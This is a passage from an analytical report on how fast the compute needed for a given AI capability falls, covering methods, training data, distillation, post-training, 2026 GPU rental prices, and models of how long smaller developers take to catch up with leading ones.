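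Extending these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the trend for notable models had reached by 2023, gives a total saving of 3,360×. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes 352×, the better balance of parameters and text 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×, including the assumed 2× for mixture-of-experts. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for about 10.4 of the 11.7 doublings, or 88%. At 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only 20×. Over the same eleven years, these totals average about 1.3× a year for a very small run and 2.1× a year for one that kept up with the trend.

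The result is a bold extrapolation, across about five orders of magnitude in compute, from experiments that took three days on eight old graphics chips. If the gap between the two exponents were up to a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even with the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed at its measured value. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than it does in these figures. The finding that two changes outweigh all the others is more robust to these variations than any particular number.

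### Methods that help small models

Sanderson and colleagues asked directly whether a developer with little compute could still benefit from better methods. They sorted methods into compute-dependent ones, which pay off mainly in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. They then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, all for 50,000 steps, and compared how quickly each variant reached a given loss. A value below 1 means that the method needed more compute than the unmodified model:

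| Method | Classed as | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

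Attention is the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the others. FlashAttention does the same calculation but moves less data around inside the chip, so it saves time but not FLOP. It cut the larger model's training from 484 to 320 minutes. Both FlashAttention and layer normalisation come with PyTorch, the free software the researchers used, so small developers can switch them on.

The results support the view that cheap, public methods exist and work in small runs, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of scale. A critic discussing *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that multi-query attention is meant to make a finished model faster to use. Its failure to reduce a small model's loss therefore doesn't show whether its benefits need scale. Much the same applies to sparse attention, whose main purpose is to handle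 very long texts. The combined saving from the supposedly scale-independent methods also fell by nearly half in the larger model. If that pattern held up, small developers would benefit more from these methods than large ones, but two model sizes are too few to tell.

### Better training data

Epoch AI's review, the source of the 10× best guess, gives a reason to doubt that model design explains most of the progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year the later model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are recognisably similar. Anson Ho therefore thinks better data may account for most of the gain, and he credits Beren Millidge with the best version of this argument.

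In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge writes that Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2, although their architecture and training setup are practically identical. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Qwen3's developers used a larger collection with a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble what the benchmarks test. Companies also pay doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and build copies of websites in which models can practise tasks. Two suppliers of such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge says he is arguing from experience and has no detailed measurements. He proposes a test that would train old and new model designs on old and new data, with the compute fixed.

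In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) picked a public model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

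These two figures would multiply to 44×, but when Patel and Han changed data and design together, the gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. They describe the two effects as mostly independent. That holds fairly well for the test scores, but the compute savings overlap here, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations.

Data quality may matter less in bigger models. A small model gains a lot from carefully chosen text because it has little capacity, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality than with many passes through a small, clean collection. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. On this evidence, the savings from better-filtered public data favour small developers.

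Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after training on $73 of computing. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, divides this 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from running the hardware better, 5× from learning methods and 8× from data. The writer has no experience of training language models and offers the split as a plausibility check. If the split is about right, learning methods and data together cut the FLOP requirement 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7× a year. Anyone can repeat the nanochat result because its code and training text are public.

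However, a published recipe often omits the pioneer's data. It may describe how the developer filtered web pages and in what proportions it mixed the sources, without including the text. Followers can sometimes rebuild a collection from such a description. OpenWebText, for example, recreates the collection of Reddit-linked pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. Followers can't rebuild a company's private practice environments or the answers it paid experts to write. Epoch AI puts the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars. Patel and Han tested neither this kind of data nor synthetic text, so their 12× figure covers only improvements that a small developer can download.

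### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation lets a follower obtain some of that missing data from a finished model. A developer gives a strong model, the teacher, many questions or tasks and records its answers, often with the working that led to them. The developer discards any it finds to be wrong and trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the rest. A developer with the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token that appears in a text. Synthetic data is the broader term for any training text that a model has written, including textbook-style explanations and exercises.

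Distillation can save a lot of training compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. But BERT was small by current standards, so this result doesn't establish that distillation saves as much for today's models.

Distillation saves compute only after somebody has trained the teacher. For example, suppose a company trains a teacher with 10^25 FLOP and then a nearly equal student with 3 × 10^23. The student is usually counted as matching its teacher with a thirty-third of the compute, but the company has used 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP in all and saved nothing in reaching the capability for the first time. Ho makes the same point about frontier progress: a developer who has never trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to reproduce its existing capabilities with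 less compute, but not to exceed them with the same amount.

A follower is better placed because someone else has already trained the teacher. Generating the student's training data still takes some compute, about two operations per parameter for each token. A dense teacher with 100 billion parameters would therefore use around 2 × 10^22 FLOP to generate 100 billion tokens, a fifteenth of what the student in the example needs. But the recipe alone isn't enough, because the follower also needs access to the teacher, either through open weights or through a paid service that allows enough queries.

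### Adding ability to a finished model

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pre-training. Since late 2024 the most important form has been reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. Because a program can check which attempts succeeded, nobody has to write example answers, and the problems can be harder than those the model already solves reliably.

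Post-training adds ability with relatively little compute because the base model's training has already covered the language, the facts and much of the mathematics. Ho and Berg (2025), as reported by Epoch AI, estimated that early reasoning models performed as well on science and mathematics benchmarks as ordinary models with about ten times the training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, the later stages took an estimated 20% of total training compute. If both figures held for the same model, a base model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need another 2.5 × 10^23 to match a conventional model trained with 10^25 on those tests. The net saving in training compute would be 8×, partly offset by longer answers that take more compute to produce. An earlier survey by Davidson and colleagues (2023), also listed by Epoch AI, usually found gains of 5× to 30× for individual post-training methods.

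Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. With 64 attempts at a problem, a model that solves it one time in twenty will produce about three correct answers. A model that solves it once in 100,000 tries will almost always produce none, which leaves the training nothing to reinforce. Forethought points to studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than large ones, and thinks reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the Transformer's saving changes with training compute, but nobody has done the same for reinforcement learning.

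A small developer can avoid much of this difficulty by downloading a large base model and paying only for the extra training. The basic method is public, but good tasks and reliable checking programs are harder to get, and the leading companies spend part of their data budgets on them.

### Why small models still improve quickly

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained more from better methods than small developers, whose progress was closer to the pace of hardware improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusively established that progress has favoured large runs. That claim is too strong for a result extrapolated from such tiny models. It also appears to conflict with the catch-up data, in which the compute needed to match the previous year's scores falls by a median of 10× to 16× a year.

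Much of the conflict arises because the groups measured different things. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM can make progress in methods look fast when training runs are getting larger. As an extreme case, Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models whose methods never change. The series improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against dense Transformers, with the saving over them assumed constant at 2×. The advantage over the LSTM can't explain why a score that GPT-4 reached in 2023 took far less compute to reach in 2025, since GPT-4 was already a Transformer. The requirement must therefore have fallen since 2023 because of something that GPT-4's developers did not use, or did not use as well.

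Even the small models in the catch-up data took a lot of compute to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, tens of millions of times as much as the runs at 10^16 FLOP and well above the 2023 level to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves. Developers at that scale can benefit from most scale-dependent improvements, but a university group with 10^20 FLOP can't. None of the catch-up studies follows models trained with so little compute.

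Distillation, data and post-training could fill much of the remaining gap. Public recipes and text improved by about 1.6× a year in Patel and Han's small runs. To reach 10× a year, other sources would have to add a factor of about 6 each year, or about 260× over three years. A thirtyfold saving from distillation and a tenfold saving from reinforcement learning would multiply to 300×, which would be enough, particularly since the catch-up data cover less than three years. But this calculation combines an old result for BERT with an estimate for early reasoning models. It also assumes that savings multiply, and they did not in either of the two sets of experiments that tested this.

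Ho also isn't convinced that distillation is enough to explain the measured progress, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress. But he thinks data explains better than scale why models improved over the past year even though training compute grew little.

If this account is right, the fast catch-up rates hold only for followers who have more than public methods and public text. With those alone, a small developer might see the compute requirement fall by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year, going by Patel and Han's experiment and the nanochat example. Rates near 10× would require access to a stronger model or data of similar value, and a budget well above that of most universities. These rates may also apply to a narrower set of abilities than the scores suggest. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008,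 because nobody chose Qwen3's training data with such posts in mind.

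## What a unit of compute costs

A follower's training cost depends on how many FLOP the run requires and on hardware price-performance, the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Better methods reduce the FLOP required. Price-performance has improved for decades because chip makers keep producing faster chips, but renting chips became more expensive in 2026.

### From FLOP to dollars

The model with 100 billion parameters in the first section took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, close to that of Nvidia's H100, and sustained 40% of it. Turning this into money takes three steps:

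1. Divide the FLOP by the sustained speed. 6 × 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 1.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds.
2. Divide by the 3,600 seconds in an hour, which gives about 4.2 million chip-hours.
3. Multiply by the price of a chip-hour. At $2, the run costs about $8.3 million.

At that price a dollar buys 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP. This figure depends as much on the chips' sustained speed as on the price. If the chips ran at only 30% of their peak speed, the same run would cost a third more.

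Two dollars per H100-hour was about the going rate for a one-year contract in early 2025, but it is now too low. In mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index covers "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The example run costs $11.4 million at that price and $14.7 million at the median advertised price of $3.53. IntuitionLabs, which compares cloud providers' price lists, found that Amazon charged $6.88 without advance commitment, or about $29 million for the run. These figures assume a single run that works first time, and exclude staff and data.

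### Buying and powering the chips

Buying the hardware takes far more money upfront. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, so the 10,000 chips that would finish the run in 17 days would cost $260 million, excluding the servers, network and building. Spread over four years of constant use, the price of each chip comes to $0.74 per hour. Rent also has to cover the rest of the server, the data centre, idle time and the provider's profit. A company that trains and runs models all year may therefore do better to buy, while a follower who wants to train one model will rent.

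Electricity is a small part of the cost. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives the H100's best efficiency as 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per second per watt, which means about 700 watts at peak speed. In 4.2 million chip-hours, the chips would use about 3 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost $300,000 at an assumed 10 cents each. Even if cooling and the rest of the equipment doubled that, electricity would make up only about 5% of the $11.4 million.

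### The long-run trend

For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total computing performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), which means it doubled every 1.7 years. Pilz and colleagues report an older study of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training, which found that performance per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021.

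Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips took over the market. The older H100 gave only 25% more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than in early 2023, while the GB300, a Blackwell chip, gave 2.3 times as much as the H100. Buyers who can't get the newest chips therefore miss most of the improvement.

A follower may also do worse than the average because the average includes chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves, priced at roughly what the two companies paid their manufacturers. Google's TPU v6e has almost six times the H100's performance per dollar on this basis, but an outside customer renting one also pays Google's margin. The series uses manufacturers' stated peak speeds and ends before the 2026 price rises.

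### Lower-precision arithmetic

Computers store each number in a fixed quantity of bits. A 32-bit number is accurate to about seven significant digits, more than most training arithmetic requires. With 16 or 8 bits, the circuits for each multiplication are smaller and the chip has less data to move, so it can do more operations per second. According to Pilz and colleagues, support for these smaller formats raised price-performance by up to a factor of ten, on top of the two-year doubling.

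Epoch AI's recent series leaves out the gain from lower precision by design. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. A developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits can therefore save money beyond the 49% a year. If the chips in the example ran twice as fast at 8 bits, the run would take 2.1 million chip-hours and cost $5.7 million at $2.74 per chip-hour. The total would still be 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so a compute threshold would apply as before.

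The saving is smaller in practice, because rounding errors can spoil training and developers keep the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. It is also limited, since going from 32 bits to 16, 8 and then 4 gives only three halvings and leaves little more to remove.

### How rents moved in 2026

Rental prices for the H100 fell for more than two years and then began to rise. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the price range for one-year contracts, excluding the cheapest and most expensive quarters of the market. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent.

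| Period | H100 rent per hour, one-year contract | Cost of the example run |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $11.3–14.2 million |
| April–June 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $9.2–10.4 million |
| October–December 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $7.9–8.8 million |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $6.0–8.1 million |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $6.3–8.5 million |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $8.3–11.3 million |
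| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $8.8–11.3 million |

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the middle of the rental price range rose by almost 40%. In *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), SemiAnalysis attributed the rise mainly to demand for AI agents, image and video generators, and open models. A shortage of memory chips pushed rents up further. Contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four and five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by much more than the extra cost of the parts, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new installations, which kept supply off the rental market. SemiAnalysis concluded that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall.

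Rents kept rising into the autumn. They had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200, according to figures from the price tracker Ornn reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Newer chips thus lost some of their price advantage. From 1 October the neocloud Nebius charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $8.50 for a B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). At those prices, the B200 provides cheaper compute only if it trains at least 1.9 times as fast as the H100.

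Part of the market weakened in November. An executive at one AI company said that rents on multi-year contracts for some of the most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% in a few weeks, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天*, a Taiwanese report. Ornn's hourly B200 price fell by only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, much less than it had risen since January. In early December three index providers still described rents as fairly stable, according to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*. Overall, rents rose substantially in 2026 and fell slightly late in the year.

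The price of compute can therefore stop falling, or even rise, while the amount needed for a given capability keeps falling. In an ordinary year, a 49% gain in price-performance and a tenfold fall in the compute requirement would together make a capability about 15 times cheaper to train. If rents rise by 35% instead, the same fall in the requirement makes it about 7 times cheaper. With that rent increase, a small developer with only public methods and data, whose requirement falls by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year, would cut its costs by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5. The increase cancels most of that developer's progress but delays a follower at the tenfold rate by less than two months.

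### Why a price is not an offer

The calculation so far assumes that a follower can buy any number of chip-hours at the same price. A large training run needs thousands of chips in one place, with very fast connections between them because they must constantly exchange results. Early in 2026, SemiAnalysis found it hard to rent even 64 H100s or H200s, and half the providers it asked had none left. AI companies reserve the largest clusters for four or five years at a time, and many renewed their contracts for older H100s.

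Contract terms can raise the cost far above that of the run itself. A follower who needed 10,000 H100s for a 17-day run but had to rent them for a full year, at $2.35 an hour each, would owe about $206 million, typically with a quarter of it due in advance. The follower could instead rent about 480 chips and train for the whole year for $9.8 million, but better methods might have made the run unnecessary by the time it finished.

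Price trends may also differ for small and large customers. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out AI chips, said in November that prices were falling for installations of up to about 5,000 GPUs but rising for some tightly connected clusters. He was defending his company's prices at the time, but The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* also quotes brokers who saw AI start-ups quietly offering spare capacity, which would help customers who need only a modest number of chips.

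A buyer who owns the chips still needs somewhere to run them. The 10,000 H100s in the example draw about 7 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment. Only 1.8% of the capacity in rented data centres worldwide was vacant in the third quarter of 2026, down from 3.5% a year earlier, according to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) reports that neoclouds in the Asia-Pacific region pay extra for faster delivery. Scarcity and high prices keep most research institutions' computing centres from getting the newest chips at all, according to HeadTopics' *HPC Market Sees 19.9% Spending Rise as Dell Surpasses HPE* (2026).

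US export rules bar Nvidia from shipping its most advanced chips to mainland China at any price, so buyers there turn to smugglers. Resellers told the *South China Morning Post* that a server with eight B300 chips cost about $3 million, compared with $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States (Freedom Bunker, *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market*, 2026). In November 2026 the US government also moved to stop Chinese firms from renting such chips in other countries.

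SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market report from September, gives 85,000 yuan a month as the highest rent in the Shanghai area for a server of H100s, which are older chips already in China. With the usual eight chips per server, that is roughly $2 per chip-hour, no more than Western customers paid. The export rules seem to have sharply raised the price of the newest chips in China, but not of every chip-hour.

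Cloud providers check their customers too. They want evidence that a new customer can pay for a large order, and American providers must refuse anyone under US sanctions. To follow a ban on renting to Chinese firms, a provider must find out who owns the company placing the order. An anonymous customer may therefore be unable to rent a large cluster even with enough money.

### What consumer graphics cards can do

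Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, seems to offer a way around these limits. Anyone can buy one in a shop in most countries, and SMM quotes a rental price in China of 1.92 yuan (a little under 30 US cents) an hour. The card's peak speed in 16-bit training arithmetic is about 1.65 × 10^14 operations per second, a sixth of the H100's. If it also sustained 40% of its peak speed, the example run would take 25 million card-hours and cost about $7 million, less than on H100s.

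Nobody could do the run at that price, though. Finishing in 17 days would take about 60,000 cards, and the 4090 lacks the fast direct links between chips that data-centre hardware has, so the cards would spend much of their time idle, waiting for data from other cards.

Memory is the other obstacle. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the program stores corrections and running averages with each parameter. A model with 1.5 billion parameters therefore fills the 4090's 24 gigabytes, before counting intermediate results. Running a finished model takes only 2 bytes per parameter at 16 bits, or half a byte if the parameters are compressed to 4 bits.

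The 30 billion parameters of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the small Chinese model from the catch-up comparison, take up about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the model runs on a single 4090. But training it from scratch on the same card would take about 370 years, even with unlimited memory. In a month, one card can perform about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, enough for small experiments. The card's owner can also adapt a downloaded model of several billion parameters by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest unchanged.

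## How cheaper training changes who can reach what

The owner of one gaming graphics card can't train a large language model today. Each fall in the compute requirement brings that owner a little closer to training one, but it also lets the richest company train a better one. Pilz and colleagues built a small mathematical model to work out who gains what. They left the equations out of the shorter version of their paper, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025.

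### From spending to performance

The model turns money into performance in two stages:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Here i is the compute investment, the dollars a developer spends on training compute, and b is the compute budget, the number of FLOP those dollars buy. The function f_h stands for hardware price-performance. The function f_a stands for algorithmic efficiency and converts FLOP into performance, p, which could be accuracy on a test. Putting one function inside the other gives performance directly from spending:

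p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

In the example run from the previous section, i is $11.4 million, which f_h converts to 6 × 10^24 FLOP at the autumn 2026 rental price. The finished model's performance then depends on f_a.

Chips and methods both tend to improve, so the same investment buys more performance each year. With t for the year:

f_c(i, t + 1) > f_c(i, t)

This inequality is the performance effect, in which a developer who spends the same sum next year gets a better model. The access effect follows if performance rises smoothly with spending, because some smaller sum next year must then buy exactly the performance that the full sum buys today. A developer who wants only that performance can therefore pay less.

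If better methods cut the compute requirement tenfold at every scale while rental prices stay the same, the $11.4 million model costs $1.14 million, which is the access effect. A developer who still spends $11.4 million gets a model that would have cost $114 million with the old methods, which is the performance effect.

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) is the source for both effects, though it studied training data instead of compute. It concludes that methods that learn from fewer examples would only partly expose data-rich companies to more competition, because the same methods also improve what those companies can do.

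### Why the largest budgets usually come first

If everyone has the same f_c and more spending always buys more performance, the biggest spender has the best model at any given date and is the first to pass each new performance level. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three groups, each with constant spending: large investors who try to advance the frontier, secondary actors such as companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little compute.

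At first, nobody can train a model with some "Capability X". As training becomes more efficient, large investors reach it first, then secondary actors, and eventually individuals. But by the time secondary actors have X, the large investors may have stayed ahead by moving on to a more demanding Capability Y.

The model's prediction applies mainly to abilities that first appear in large general-purpose AI models, because some specialised capabilities need little compute. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, so a university could pioneer a capability of that kind.

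### How long a follower waits

The model has no dates in it, but the catch-up rate supplies them. Suppose a capability needs R FLOP today, a follower can afford B, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After T years the requirement is R/g^T. Setting this equal to B gives the wait:

T = ln(R/B) / ln(g)

If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP and a follower can afford 10^24, R/B is 100. At $2.74 per H100-hour, with chips running at 40% of their peak speed, those amounts cost about $190 million and $1.9 million. The follower waits 4.2 years if g is 3, 1.7 years if g is 16, and 1.1 years if g is 60. The wait grows with the logarithm of R/B, so a follower with a tenth of the money waits only 50% longer.

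A growing budget shortens the wait. If the number of FLOP that the follower can afford grows by a factor of h each year, the formula becomes

T = ln(R/B) / (ln(g) + ln(h))

With constant spending and price-performance improving by 49% a year, h is 1.49. If the follower also doubles its spending every year, h is about 3.

| Yearly fall in the compute requirement | Wait with a fixed number of FLOP | Wait with fixed spending and cheaper chips | Wait with spending that doubles yearly and cheaper chips |
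|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 3× | 4.2 years | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 16× | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 1.0 years | 0.9 years |

A growing budget helps a follower most when training methods improve slowly. It saves the follower four years if methods improve 2× a year, but less than three months if they improve 60× a year. Rising chip rents lengthen the wait. If rents rose by 35% every year, a follower with fixed spending would wait 5.8 years if methods improved 3× a year, but only 1.9 years at 16×.

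Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time before many less wealthy groups can reproduce a capability, and they expect it to usually be short. The formula also gives a short period for a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute, provided the high catch-up rates apply to that follower.

These rates may not apply to an individual, who has far less compute than the developers in the catch-up data. A gaming card can perform about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP in a month. By the same formula, its owner could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP after 12 years if compute requirements fell 3× a year, 4.8 years at 16×, or 3.2 years at 60×. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain AI, says that controlling compute would probably stop working if, for example, one consumer card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. But an individual relying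 on public methods and data might gain only 1.5× to 2× a year, which would make the wait 19 to 33 years, even ignoring the card's limited memory.

### When the gains are unequal

In the simple model, every developer has the same methods and chip prices. In practice, the leaders employ many of the best researchers, find many of the improvements first and publish less than they used to. Those that design their own chips probably also get them earlier and more cheaply than outside customers do. A follower therefore works with the f_c of one or two years earlier, which lengthens its wait by the same amount.

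The effect on the gap between developers also depends on the type of improvement. Tucker and colleagues distinguish improvements that multiply everybody's data by the same factor from those that add the same fixed amount to everybody's. Applied to compute, multiplication preserves the ratio between developers. For example, 10^26 and 10^24 FLOP might become the equivalent of 10^27 and 10^25. Addition gives the developer with less compute a larger relative gain. If both developers can start from a free open model equivalent to 10^25 FLOP for each of them, they have the equivalent of 1.1 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the gap shrinks from a hundredfold to tenfold.

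Scale-dependent improvements, however, save little compute in small training runs, so a small developer may wait much longer to reach a given capability than a single average rate of improvement implies.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, with modest contributions from shared methods and from techniques specific to one developer. The study finds that developer-specific techniques matter more for fitting an existing capability into a smaller, cheaper model. If so, keeping those techniques secret does more to slow a leading developer's followers than to extend the frontier.

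### When budgets are unequal

The number of developers the access effect adds depends on how many have budgets just below the current cost. Budgets come in clusters, so the number of developers able to repeat a capability can stay flat for years and then jump. Imagine that three companies can spend $190 million on a training run, 20 organisations can spend $20 million, and several thousand small groups can spend $100,000. If the cost of a $190 million model falls tenfold a year, the 20 organisations can afford it within a year. Nobody else can afford it for more than two years after that, because nobody has a budget in between. Then several thousand groups can afford it at almost the same time.

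Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that constant spending is the simple model's least realistic assumption. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023, an increase of 2.8× a year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the hardware and energy cost of leading training runs has grown by about 3.5× a year since 2020. At that pace, a single leading run would cost over a billion dollars by 2027.

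This growth puts the leaders' next capabilities further beyond a follower's budget when they first appear, but it doesn't lengthen the follower's wait for a capability that already exists.

### Ceilings and diminishing returns

Followers can catch up with leaders when performance on a task has a ceiling. Classifiers passed 99% accuracy on handwritten digits in the early 2000s, and since then even an enormous budget could add almost nothing. The ceiling can also come from how a program is used. A voice control that has to recognise twenty commands doesn't work any better if its model also learns rare words. Once a leader reaches the ceiling, cheaper training can't improve its results any further (the performance effect), but it still lets followers reach the same ceiling one after another (the access effect).

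Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns do much the same for language models in general. They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on training, with a leader who starts with the same $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. The gap between the two models' losses is

gap = A × [(g_a × g_h)^t × C0]^(−α) − A × [(g_i × g_a × g_h)^t × C0]^(−α)

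C0 is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10^20 FLOP by their figures. Both developers benefit from better methods (g_a = 2.8 a year) and better hardware (g_h = 1.4), but only the leader benefits from growing investment (g_i = 3.6). A and α are constants from a scaling law like that of Hoffmann and colleagues. Since α is only 0.155, large differences in compute produce only small differences in loss.

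With these values, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years it is 0.09, even though the leader is spending about $340 million and the meek developer is still spending $1,000. The date of the peak depends heavily on the exponent α. With the value from Kaplan and colleagues' earlier scaling law, the gap peaks after about ten years.

The argument is weakest in its step from loss to usefulness. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three researchers, revises the conclusion. It proves that the gap always closes in the long run on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a measure without a limit, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

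The capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues rises with the logarithm of compute. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of b each year and the follower's by a smaller factor of a, the difference between the logarithms of their compute grows by ln(b/a) each year.

One set of test results can even show both patterns. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports a model's time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Fogelson and colleagues start a leader and a fixed-budget follower together at the level of GPT-4. They assume that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months and that the follower moves along the same path at 55% of the leader's speed. Their constants give these results:

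| Years after the start | Leader's time horizon | Follower's time horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 75% | 42% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

After ten years, the choice of model will hardly matter to someone who only needs one-hour tasks done, but someone who wants to hand over a project lasting years will have to use the leader's model. The researchers describe the curves as stylised estimates, and no trend is certain to hold for ten years. Even so, whether followers are catching up depends on the measure, so any claim that they are needs to state which one it uses.

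Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson themselves named other cases their argument might not cover. They modelled systems that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, which contains a limited amount to learn. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what a model learns from, and the researchers were unsure whether the gap would still close with these methods.

### When a small lead decides the outcome

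Even when models are close to the maximum score, a small difference in accuracy can matter a lot. A model that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 99.9% right would score almost the same on a benchmark of single steps. On a job of 100 steps, each of which has to succeed, the first would finish 37% of the time and the second 90%.

In direct competition, only the difference in capability between competitors matters. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of algorithmic trading, where a marginal speed advantage can capture the profit, and lawsuits, where one side has to defeat the other's argument. In chess, the value of a stronger program depends on the opponent. A program running on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger one gives no further advantage against people, though it still beats the program on the phone.

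If cheaper training helps all developers equally, their ranking doesn't change, so in a winner-take-all market the same company keeps winning. Tucker and colleagues describe two ways cheaper training could even strengthen the leaders. First, a self-driving car can hardly be sold until it is safe enough, so an improvement that gets only one or two companies to that point gives them the whole market for a while. Second, large companies have more customers to sell a better model to. If an improvement raises the time people spend with a service by 5%, a service with a billion users gains a thousand times as much as one with a million.

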